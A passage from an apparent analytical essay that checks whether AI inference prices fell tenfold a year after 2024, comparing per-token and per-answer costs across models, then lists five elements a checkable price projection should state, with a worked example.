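Cheaper electricity probably won't lower inference prices much. Farmer and Lafond found that the inflation-adjusted price of coal was about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890. They do show solar panels getting about 10% cheaper each year, but panels are only part of the cost of a reliable power supply.

### Testing the tenfold rule after 2024

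Appenzeller described a tenfold yearly decline two years ago, long enough ago to check whether it continued. The result depends on whether one measures the price per token or the cost of an answer.

The table's comparison of prices per token starts with three models on sale at the end of 2024 that had similar scores on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. It compares their blended prices with the $0.20 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Luna at its launch on September 22, 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, could score about 75% on that benchmark, so GPT-6 Luna should easily match all three.

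| Model | Score | Price at the end of 2024 | Fall to $0.20 | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | $6.00 | 30-fold | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | $0.48 | 2.4-fold | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | None | Below 1 |

The three models differ by only four points, yet the price decline to the same end point ranges from sevenfold a year to nothing, depending on which model it is measured from. Someone paying for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have saved a lot by switching, but DeepSeek already offered much of that saving in 2024. A test of how the lowest price of a capability level changes should start with the cheapest model that had reached that level.

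These rates are minimums, since some small open-weight model may match the old scores for less than GPT-6 Luna costs. In Du's data on 318 models on the OpenRouter marketplace in March 2026, the lowest input price was $0.01 per million tokens, so the input price of matching Phi 4 had fallen at most 12-fold in about 15 months, or 7.4-fold a year.

The limit is tighter for the weaker of Appenzeller's two levels, an MMLU score of 42. It cost $0.06 in November 2024, so its price can have fallen at most sixfold by March 2026, or 3.7-fold a year. A tenfold yearly fall would have brought it to about $0.0025 by March and to $0.0006 by November 2026. The rule therefore failed for this level, at least up to March. In Zhu's data, the lowest prices for levels available in January 2025 also fell more slowly than the rule predicts, by only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year.

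Sellers may have little reason to make weak models even cheaper. At $0.01 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $10. Sellers can attract more business by offering a better model at a similar price, but a test that tracks the price of reaching the old score does not capture that improvement.

In the example that Tabarrok repeats, by contrast, the cost of an answer fell faster than tenfold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. A tenfold yearly decline would have cut the cost about 30-fold over the same period, to $0.01, which is 25 times the actual cost.

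OpenAI's price cut in July 2026 probably accounts for much of the difference. At Luna's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 would pay for at most 67 tokens of output, ignoring the cost of the question. At the reduced price of $1.20, it would pay for up to 333, which is more plausible. If the figure uses the reduced price, the cost the day before the cut was about $0.002, and the decline up to that point was 150-fold rather than 750-fold, still well above the tenfold rule. CatalystNeuro's estimate that the cost per task fell thirtyfold over the past year also exceeds the tenfold rule, but it was published three weeks after the price cut and may depend on it too.

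The two results fit the finding that costs fall fastest when a performance level is new. Models had first reached an MMLU score of 42 three years before Appenzeller wrote, when that level was already very cheap, and its price then fell more slowly than the tenfold rule predicted. A GPQA Diamond score of 75% was new and expensive in January 2025, and its price fell faster than the rule predicted.

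### How to state a projection

A projection is useful only if somebody else can later check it. That requires five pieces of information.

1. **The capability level.** Name the benchmark, the score and the date when a model first reached it. A price category is a poor substitute. Du reports that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years, but defines an economy model as one that costs less than 50 cents per million input tokens. When a mid-priced model gets cheap enough, it moves into that category and raises the average.
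2. **The price.** Say whether it is per token, per attempt or per correct answer, and whether it is the lowest price on offer or the average that buyers pay. Leave out temporary discounts, or report them separately.
3. **The window.** Give the first and last prices behind the rate, with their dates, and the date the projection is for. Farmer and Lafond got the best forecasts from the longest records they tested, with 16 yearly changes, so a rate from the past six months should not replace one from three years without a good reason.
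4. **The range.** Give the assumed s and the number of yearly changes behind the trend. If the projection uses separate rates for hardware, algorithms and margins, state the limit on each.
5. **What would show it wrong.** Choose a date well before the end of the projection, and say which prices on that date would be too high or too low.

For example, someone might project that the lowest list-price cost per task of matching Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's current index will fall fivefold a year from December 2026, making it 125 times lower by December 2029. With s = 0.5, a trend based on three yearly changes, and the squared errors doubled, the 95% range is a fall of about 4- to 3,700-fold.

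The projection could first be checked after one year. The same formula gives a 95% range of about fivefold either way around the expected fivefold fall, so the cost should be between unchanged and 25 times lower. If it has risen, or fallen more than 25-fold, the projection needs a different rate or a larger s. The check would also help settle whether new levels get cheaper faster than older ones. If the decline slows with age, as Roodman and Bye found, the cost of matching a new model should fall nearly 40-fold in its first year, and a constant fivefold rate would fail the test by December 2027.
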